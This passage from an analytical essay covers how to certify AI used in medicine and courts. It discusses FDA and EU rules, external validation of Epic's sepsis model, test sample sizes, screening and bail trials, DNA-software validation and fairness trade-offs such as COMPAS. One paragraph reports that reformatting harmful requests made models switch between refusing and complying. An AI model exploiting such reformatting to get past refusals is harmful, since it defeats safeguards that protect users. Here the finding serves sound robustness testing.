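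The main change in 2026 concerned software that gives a single recommendation. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 2022 version of the guidance required more than one recommendation and was stricter about risk scores. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not changed its reading of the statute or defined "clinically appropriate". The software is therefore still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without asking Congress. For now, each company judges for itself whether its product qualifies.

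Sara Gerke, a law professor, would instead widen the legal definition of a medical device. Her proposal, summarised in The Regulatory Review, predates the new guidance. Her main example is a model that reads a cancer patient's records and predicts whether the patient will die within six months. She argues that such a model probably isn't a device, because predicting death is not diagnosis, treatment or prevention. Yet a wrong prediction could lead a doctor to stop treatment. She wants Congress to add software intended for the "prediction or prognosis of disease or other conditions or mortality" to the definition.

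FDA oversight now depends largely on whether the user can review the software's reasoning. Gerke would instead have the agency oversee every tool that makes decisions about critical or serious conditions, even if a doctor can check its reasoning, and tools for minor conditions only if nobody can. Where a transparent model performs better than an opaque one, the maker would have to use the transparent one. Otherwise the FDA would verify the opaque model, with clinical trials if necessary.

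Her reordering seems right for serious conditions. A doctor who can review a prediction may not have the time or the statistical training to do it well, and the FDA itself cites people's tendency to over-trust software. But the change would require more reviews from the FDA, which has just decided to do fewer.

### Three systems on both sides of the Atlantic

| System | European Union | United States |
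|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reader | High-risk through device law, with assessment by a notified body | A medical device |
| Predictor of death within six months, using a cancer patient's records | Probably the same as the X-ray reader | Probably free of FDA enforcement if a clinician can review its basis and the decision is not urgent |
| Pretrial risk score | High-risk as a listed use, with assessment by the provider | Outside device law, with no comparable federal regulator |

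The X-ray reader is easy to classify because analysing an image is enough to make software a device in the United States. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a suggested diagnosis. Two products could therefore put the same sentence in a patient's report but have to meet very different evidence requirements.

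The EU and the US treat mortality predictors differently. EU device law already lists prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make something a medical device, much as Gerke wants Congress to do. The FDA's guidance includes a tool similar to her example, one that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. The agency lists it among the single-answer products that it will not regulate. It still oversees a tool that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care. Gerke had worried that the US definition of a device would not cover mortality predictors. The FDA apparently thinks that the definition can cover them but has chosen not to act on some of them, so patients face those tools without FDA oversight, just as they would if the definition did not cover them.

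An opaque predictor could still fail the fourth condition. The guidance describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The tool counts as a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses, whether the test data were separate from the training data, or which factors drove a recommendation. This gives companies a good reason to disclose more, although a company that thinks it has disclosed enough can sell its product without asking the agency first.

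The pretrial score looks like a clear listed use in Europe, and its provider can't claim the exemption because the score profiles defendants. It is less clear whether the score is an AI system at all. The Act's definition, reproduced in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), covers a system that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. A machine-learning model does that, but a checklist that adds fixed points for age and past convictions arguably doesn't, particularly if a person chose the points by hand. If so, European law may miss the same simple scores that Tutt's scale missed.

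### A trial of self-certification

Many listed systems will depend on their provider's own assessment. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried such an assessment on software that reads emotions from faces, taken from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and rebuilt the original model so that they could fix any problems they found.

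The rebuilt model chose the right one of four emotions 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it assigned the four emotions nearly equal probabilities. Its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, and its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread probability across the emotions, was 1.38, just below the maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39. The documentation reported only accuracy, so it did not reveal this. The training images had no labels for age, race or sex, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness.

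The researchers added images and demographic labels and built a larger network. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% they required, and confidence rose to 79%. If 79% is the average over all answers, the new model is overconfident. Accuracy for men and women differed by less than four percentage points. The gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was almost eight points, which the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70, accuracy was only 46%. The researchers did not correct this because they could not find more images of older faces and because older people were not the installation's main audience.

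The model passed the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, but this did not make it legal to sell as a high-risk system. Autischer and colleagues had time to examine only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the relevant standards were unfinished, so passing it created no legal presumption that the model complied with the Act. The Act also requires a quality management system, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment. Emotion recognition counts as biometric, so that assessment would need a notified body until the standards exist.

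The exercise improved the software and revealed a fault that a review of the paperwork had missed. But the people who built the model also decided which gaps mattered. A commercial provider with a launch date would have less reason to rebuild its product than the three academics had.

### How wording shrinks the proof

A maker could get a failing model certified by narrowing its intended use. If a certifier required 60% accuracy in every age group, the emotion model would fail because of its poor result for older faces. If its maker then declared it suitable only for people under 70, it would pass without new code or tests, since its accuracy for everyone younger was above 68%.

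European law leaves room for this because it ties accuracy to purpose. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the Commission's explanation that accuracy means a system's ability to perform the task "for which it has been designed". For example, one maker of chest X-ray readers might claim that its product finds any abnormality in any patient. It would then need evidence on children, blurred bedside images and dozens of diseases. Another might claim only that its product flags collapsed lungs in adults, for a radiologist who will read every image anyway. That maker would need evidence on one condition, and it could argue that the radiologist will catch the product's misses.

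The second maker may be honest about what it has tested, and a modest claim backed by good evidence is more useful to a hospital than a grand claim that lacks it. But if the hospital uses the product on everybody, a certificate for the narrow use is little evidence of how well the product works for most patients.

In the United States, a few words on a product's label can determine whether the FDA reviews it. The FDA does not review a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts them for the next 24 hours. It reviews software that sorts patients with acute back pain after an injury, but not software that sorts patients with chronic back pain. These distinctions are sensible because doctors scrutinize urgent advice less, but companies can also learn from them which words to leave off a label to avoid review.

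A vendor could describe its score as a tool for planning support after release, knowing that judges will see it at bail hearings. The EU's rule on safety components offers some protection against this, since it depends on what happens if the component fails as well as on its stated purpose. But the rule covers danger to health, safety and property, so it doesn't protect a defendant whom a judge wrongly detains. A certifier could guard against misleading descriptions by asking buyers how they will use a system before accepting the vendor's account. It could also reject descriptions that leave out people on whom the buyer will obviously use the system. Certifying police tools separately for each use, as Friedman and colleagues considered, would need the same inquiry.

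General-purpose language models are the hardest to classify, because their makers can decline to name any medical or legal use. Under the amended AI Act, a company that turns such a system into a diagnostic tool takes over the provider's duties. The original developer normally has to supply documentation and technical access, but not if it has clearly said that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The company would then have to prove the safety of a model it may not be able to inspect.

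## Proving that a system is safe and works

After establishing what a system is for, a certifier has to decide how much proof to demand. The least demanding is the maker's own test, usually on records the company already holds. *External validation* is harder to pass, because outsiders test the system on people and places whose data was not used to build it. In *silent running*, the system scores live cases while staff work without seeing its output. The most demanding proof is a randomised trial, in which professionals handle randomly chosen cases with the tool and the rest without it.

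### An outside test of a vendor's figures

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's first sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays there. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes as within Epic's recommended range. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Patients had sepsis in about 12% of the stays with an alert. In most of the cases the model caught, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert (about one in 38) involved a patient with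 sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic took its sepsis cases from billing records and dated the start of each from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. According to Wong and colleagues, the model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could score well partly by detecting that a doctor had already acted. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A certifier who checked only Epic's arithmetic would have found no mistake, so certifiers need to define the outcome before anyone runs a test.

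Testing at one outside hospital is not enough either. Across several outside tests of the first model, AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences between the hospitals' patients may partly explain this range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A vendor that chose its own test site could have picked a hospital where the model appeared to work well.

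The rebuilt 2022 version did better than the old one at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the new version as "locally trained", meaning it is adapted to each hospital's past records before use. Hundreds of hospitals therefore run slightly different models. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could overwhelm its nurses with alerts or miss most sepsis cases.

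More than 100 health organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a certifier wants to show that a system gives a dangerous answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The calculation works like the one for Tutt's self-driving car. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, so the certifier needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

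A single failure makes a large difference, because the bound rises to about 4.74/*n*.

| Failures | 95% upper bound after 3,000 tests | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 390 | 7,750 |

The certifier should fix the number of tests in advance. Otherwise a maker could keep testing and stop at a lucky moment.

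The same calculation applies to the Metropolitan Police's "just one false alert" from almost half a million faces in Croydon. If that count is accurate, it is compatible with a true false-alert rate of up to about 1 in 100,000 faces. The formula also assumes that future faces will resemble those already scanned, and these scans came from one place with one set of cameras.

Measuring sensitivity takes many patients, because only those with the condition count. To measure a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*d*² patients with the condition. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 457. If 2% of patients have the condition, the tester has to follow about 22,850 patients to find that many.

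A cheaper method is to collect 457 known cases from an archive and mix them with healthy ones. The certifier then can't take the positive predictive value directly from the results, because disease is far more common in the mixture than in a real clinic. An archive also contains only the cases that somebody eventually diagnosed, so a kind of tumour that every doctor overlooks will be missing from the test.

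These formulas assume independent tests. Ten scans of the same patient provide little more evidence than one, and 3,000 scans from a single machine may all share that machine's quirks.

### Silent running on live cases

A system that performs well on old records may not perform as well in a working clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 archived mammograms, the system caught 54.1% of cancers, while the first radiologist to read each image caught 43.7%. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers that surfaced after the screening, during 39 months of follow-up. The system wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women, slightly more than the radiologist's 4.8%.

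The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases. The live data differed from the archive enough that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. If the sites had gone straight from the archive study to live use, they might have discovered the problem through unnecessary recalls or missed cancers.

Running a tool silently also prevents it from influencing its own test. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient would then count as a case that the model had predicted. Early treatment might also prevent sepsis and make a useful alert look like a false alarm. The new Epic model was live during the study, while the old one ran silently beside it. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new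 model went live, so the distortion was probably small, but running the new model silently would have avoided this doubt.

Testers have to agree beforehand what they will do if a system running silently, with its output hidden from staff, detects a problem that appears life-threatening and that staff have missed. Silent testing also doesn't show how doctors would have reacted to the output, which can matter more than the model's accuracy.

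### A randomised trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial tested software and radiologists working together, as they might in Sweden's screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as in ordinary screening. In the other, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

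The main outcome was *interval cancer*, a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the woman's last screening. This is a better measure than the number of tumours found, which a programme can raise by detecting tumours that would never have caused harm. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 and 93 women.

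That difference is too small to establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial was designed only to test *non-inferiority*, meaning whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out a 20% increase in the rate of interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed. The true rate with AI could still be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher.

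Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. It was higher with AI across ages and breast densities, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The confidence interval for the AI group's sensitivity still ran from 76.4% to 84.2%, about four points either way, because the group's roughly 53,000 women had only about 420 cancers. That is slightly fewer than the 457 in the example above.

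A health service may want a method that has only been shown to be not much worse than current practice if it saves staff time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. A clinic short of radiologists would benefit greatly from that even if the cancer results were equal. But if the maker advertised fewer missed cancers, a certifier would have to ask for a bigger trial.

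*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had demonstrated higher cancer detection. No trial had yet reported on deaths. Trials are also slow. The last women joined the MASAI trial in December 2022 and its interval-cancer results appeared in early 2026, by which time a maker could have replaced its software several times.

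A certifier can't reasonably demand a trial of this size for every product. Such a trial makes most sense where the tool removes a human check, as MASAI's software did with the second radiologist. For software that only adds a check, good external validation followed by silent running could be enough.

### Testing whether a risk score helps a court

Pretrial risk scores predict about as well as Epic's first sepsis model did. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six such tools, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The paper also argues that a court needs to know more than how well a score predicts. A judge may predict better than the score because the judge has seen things the score leaves out. Even a score that predicts better than the judge changes nothing if the judge ignores it.

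Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this in a randomized trial. At a first hearing there, a court officer called a commissioner decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must deposit cash. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age, record and current charge to score the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns the scores and the flag into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

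Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare decisions without knowing this. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people, and 750 in each half would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. The number should be about the same in both halves because cases were assigned at random. If commissioners with the score release 600 of these people on a signature, and commissioners without it release 570, the first group demanded cash needlessly from 150 people and the second from 180. The court can count the 600 and the 570 by checking who stayed out of trouble after release. It doesn't need to know the 750, because the difference is 30 whatever that number is.

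If a court agreed to randomise who sees the score, a certifier could test court software properly despite the missing outcomes. The test would show whether decisions improved overall, but not whether any particular decision was right.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The score made no significant difference to how often commissioners made the wrong decision. Their decisions differed from its recommendation in about 30% of cases when they didn't have the score and about 25% when they did. Always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to commissioners, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

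The final results also showed no clear benefit from the score. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the score did influence commissioners. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. Yet 28% of all people in the first group and 27% in the second were involved in new criminal activity, a difference easily explained by chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

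Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons, neither certain. The score did not separate people well, since those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. Bail itself also seemed to have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released on a signature but behave under a condition such as a small deposit. If that is right, even a perfect prediction could hardly have improved the outcome, and testing the software alone would not have revealed this.

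The county announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that courts would receive the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the trial's final results. The trial found no harm, so defendants may have lost little, but officials could not have known that when they decided.

### Validating DNA-mixture software

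Laboratories test DNA programs on mixtures they make from the DNA of known donors. For *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022) created more than 280 profiles containing DNA from two to five people and ran over 2,600 analyses on them. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix, a widely used commercial program, gave consistent results across different equipment and proportions of DNA in a study of 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories.

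Forensic scientists call the program's output a *likelihood ratio*. A tester who mixed the sample knows whether the suspect contributed, but not what the ratio should be, so two programs can disagree without either being plainly wrong. On mixtures, the ratios from EuroForMix, an open-source alternative to STRmix, are generally within a factor of ten of STRmix's. One program might report a million where the other reports several million.

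Testers can partly check a program that interprets DNA mixtures by running it on people who are not in the mixture. The program reports a ratio, which is the probability of the readings if the suspect contributed divided by their probability if a stranger did. For strangers, this ratio should average 1. To calculate the average, testers multiply each possible ratio by the probability of its readings if a stranger contributed. This cancels the division and leaves the probabilities of the readings if the suspect contributed, which add up to 1. Since the ratio is never negative, an average of 1 means that at most 1 in 1,000 strangers can get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If more than 1 in 1,000 do, the program is overstating its evidence.

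By the rule for clean tests, checking this at a ratio of 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent comparisons. At a ratio of a billion it takes about three billion, more than any laboratory can do with real samples. Ratios that large therefore depend much more on the program's statistical assumptions than on test results. A certificate could state the highest ratio that testing supports, along with the number of contributors and the smallest amount of DNA in the tests.

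*When algorithms testify* explains that the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods gives laboratories guidance on validation. But laboratories mostly run the tests themselves, and outsiders have had trouble checking them. A 2021 draft review by NIST, quoted in ISHI News' *NIST Publishes Review of DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods*, found "not enough publicly available data" for an independent assessment of reliability. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), has a supplement that collects the publicly available validation and proficiency results. A certifier could help by making publication of the raw results a condition of the certificate.

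Butler and colleagues also separate the question of whose DNA is in a sample from the question of how it got there. Laboratories can now produce a profile from a few skin cells, which might have reached a knife handle through a handshake. A jury can therefore misunderstand what happened even when a program correctly identifies who contributed the DNA.

### A certificate based on a failure rate

The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but gives no number. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set one. For each kind of system, the authority would fix an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, the range of disturbances the system must withstand. It would publish both before testing began. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate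 and which an engineer can't calculate.

A statistical test would then decide whether the system met the limit. For a scan reader, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The tester picks a scan that the model reads correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with more noise or blur, all within the domain.
2. The model scores every copy. The tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
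3. The tester checks whether these values follow a bell curve, applying a mathematical transformation if they don't. The curve then gives the probability that a wrong answer would win, even if none did in the sample.
4. The tester repeats this for a random selection of scans, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The tester needs no access to the code, but a product that displays only "flagged" or "not flagged" would also have to show its confidence scores. Anyone with the same settings could repeat the test and challenge the certificate. On small aviation networks of about 300 artificial neurons, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates were within 1% of the exact values. They took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

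The weakest assumption is that the values follow a bell curve. If they don't, the guarantee fails, and Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the domain until the values fit. That is honest if the certificate states what it leaves out, but it gives the maker another way to shrink the claim until the product passes. Random sampling can also miss a narrow fault, such as a particular pattern of glare that always causes an error. If the hospital's scans fall outside the domain, the certified rate no longer applies.

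A more basic limitation for medicine and policing is that the test starts from cases the model gets right, so it measures how easily a small disturbance makes a correct answer wrong but not how often the model is wrong without one. A sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases could pass if its correct answers were stable.

Allowing for sampling error also takes a lot of data. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the margin at √(ln(1/α)/(2*n*)) for *n* scans, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 1.5 million scans even if every one gave a perfect result, compared with 3,000 under the simple rule for clean tests. In Levy and Perl's worked example, an automatic braking system for cars with a limit of one failure in a billion and 99% confidence, the formula requires more than two billion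 billion images. They describe how the certification would proceed but report no measurements from it.

The proposal that an authority should publish numerical thresholds is still good, and it does not depend on the robustness test. For a sepsis alert, a certifier could already set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false positive rate, and check both by external validation. The robustness test would be a useful supplement for software that reads images.

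### Testing answers in free text

Language models are harder to test because their answers can be partly right, or right with a dangerous omission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes tasks such as finding a tumour on an image from open-ended ones, in which a clinician turns scattered information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, which both involve spotting things in images.

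To count failures in written answers, testers first have to set yes-or-no questions about them. For an assistant that advises patients, clinicians can write criteria for each test case before they see any answers, such as whether the assistant asked how long the chest pain had lasted, told the patient to go to hospital, or invented a test result. Graders then mark the answers without knowing which system or doctor wrote them. For a model that summarises court files, a tester could borrow the DNA laboratories' method and plant known facts in mock files, then count how many appear in the summary.

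Marking thousands of answers takes a long time, so testers may use another language model as the grader. The certifier must compare the grader's errors with those of human experts. Suppose the grader detects 80% of dangerous answers and flags none in 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 1 in 800, instead of the 1 in 1,000 it would be if the grader detected every dangerous answer.

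A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded or formatted. Levy and Perl cite 2025 experiments in which Stanovsky and colleagues changed the formatting of harmful requests without changing their meaning. Leading models switched between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%. A certifier therefore has to ask each question in several ways, including with the misspellings and rambling found in real patients' writing. But ten versions each of 300 questions are not 3,000 independent tests, since a model that misunderstands a condition may fail all ten versions of a question about it.

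The robustness test described above can partly help with this. When researchers replaced single characters in a text to imitate typing errors, the test estimated that a model's output stayed stable 94.44% of the time, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. However, the underlying scores often failed the bell-curve check, so the method could not offer a formal guarantee. Stable output also doesn't show that a model's advice is good, because a model can give the same bad advice every time.

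None of these tests involves a person using the assistant. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, and a tired doctor may accept a fluent answer without questioning it. The Dane County design would suit this problem. Researchers would randomly choose which doctors or patients can use the assistant, and independent experts would judge the doctors' or patients' decisions.

### Signs of weak proof

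A certifier should be suspicious of a single accuracy figure for a rare condition. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app advertised as detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If 2 people in 1,000 had melanoma, an app that told everyone they were healthy would also be 99.8% accurate. An accuracy figure also counts a missed cancer the same as an unnecessary appointment, though few patients would consider them equally bad.

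Leaving cases out of a test can change how accurate a system appears. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count was available yet, because those scores were erratic. They therefore excluded patients who already had sepsis by then, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases if the excluded patients count as missed.

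A test result can also depend on the unit being evaluated, such as a whole hospital stay or a single score. At Emory, the new Epic model had an AUROC of 0.90 when evaluated by hospital stay, and 25% of its alerts were right. When each score was evaluated on whether it correctly predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC was 0.86, but only 4% of scores above the threshold were right. Both sets of figures are accurate, and a vendor could advertise either, but the second would be more useful to a nurse who has to respond within a few hours.

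Average performance can hide wide variation. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools many studies and finds an average AUROC of about 0.89 for software reading mammograms alone, but estimates that the AUROC in a new screening programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

Finally, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies of risk scores report *calibration*, which is whether events happen as often as the system predicts. Among defendants with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should miss court or be arrested. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order in which a system ranks people. If a tool doubled every defendant's predicted risk, its AUROC would stay the same, but judges who took its percentages literally would think every defendant was twice as likely to miss court or be arrested.

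## Proving that a system is fair

A system with good overall accuracy can still make most of its mistakes on one group of people. To guard against this, a certifier has to decide which groups to compare, which error matters, how large a gap to tolerate, and what the maker must do if the gap is larger.

Which errors to compare between groups depends on how the system is used. A sepsis alert mainly harms patients whose sepsis it misses, so a hospital would want similar sensitivity across sexes, ages and ethnic groups. A police face search mainly harms innocent people it puts forward as suspects, so the false positive rate matters more. If the gap between groups is too large, the certifier might refuse the certificate, require the maker to retrain the system or restrict its intended use. But a restriction may deprive the worse-served group of a tool that would still have helped them.

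Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act warns against discriminatory effects but gives no measure of fairness. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports a similar gap in medicine, which has checklists for spotting bias but no agreed numerical method for routinely checking models in use.

### Four measures of fairness

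*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the measures that dominate arguments about court risk scores. For a tool that flags people as likely to be arrested again, they work as follows.

| Measure | People the tester looks at | What must match between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Those with no new arrest | The share whom the tool flagged |
| Equal sensitivity | Those with a new arrest | The share whom the tool flagged |
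| Equal positive predictive value | Those whom the tool flagged | The share with a new arrest |
| Calibration | Those with the same score | The share with a new arrest |

A defendant who would not go on to commit a crime has most reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge sees only the score and wants to know what it means, so predictive value and calibration matter more to the judge. Calibration has to hold at every score, while predictive value is an average over everyone above a threshold. A calibrated score can therefore have different predictive values for different groups, for instance if most of one group's flagged members score just above the threshold.

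Some writers also propose that a tool should flag the same share of every group. Chouldechova finds this hard to justify for risk scores, and it would be odd to require equal shares regardless of what people later do.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a share *p* of a group will be arrested again. This is the group's *base rate*. Of 1,000 people, the tool correctly flags 1,000 × *p* × TPR, where TPR is its sensitivity. For each correct flag it also raises (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is its positive predictive value. Dividing the wrong flags by the 1,000 × (1 − *p*) people who will not be arrested again gives the false positive rate:

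FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If a tool has the same predictive value and sensitivity in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for the two groups must differ. The table shows this for a tool with 60% sensitivity and 60% predictive value in both groups.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Will be arrested again | 500 | 300 |
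| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will not be arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second. The maker could equalise the false positive rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then the sensitivities or the predictive values would diverge.

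Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. If a score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the true frequency of arrest in each group, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of people who will be arrested again and *x* the average score of those who will not. Then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless the predictor is perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1).

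Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all of them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to a judge who estimates risk unaided, so keeping software out of court would not remove the conflict and would make it harder to measure.

### The dispute over COMPAS

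The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a risk score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as a flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results, shown here in the terms used above.

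| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants because it wrongly flagged them almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at nearly the same rate, and other researchers showed that the score was calibrated. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the score's customers, mainly judges, and that the score looked very different to people wrongly classed as future criminals.

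Both sides were right about the numbers. By the formula, if COMPAS had had the same sensitivity and predictive value for white defendants as for Black ones, the white false positive rate would still have been only about 27%, leaving a gap of 17 percentage points out of the actual 21. To close that gap, Northpointe would have had to give up equal predictive values or build a far better predictor, because the gap did not come from a programming mistake it could fix.

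The base rates themselves are open to doubt because they count arrests, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, even a perfectly calibrated score will present that disparity to the judge as higher risk. Separately, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling ProPublica's records had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

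COMPAS looks less fair by Northpointe's own measure when the groups are men and women. Among people whom COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of women. A judge who treated the rating the same way for both sexes would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. A certifier who compared only racial groups would have missed the disparity between men and women.

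### When a system predicts the wrong thing

All four measures compare a system's output with an outcome, so they can mislead if the outcome is poorly chosen. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

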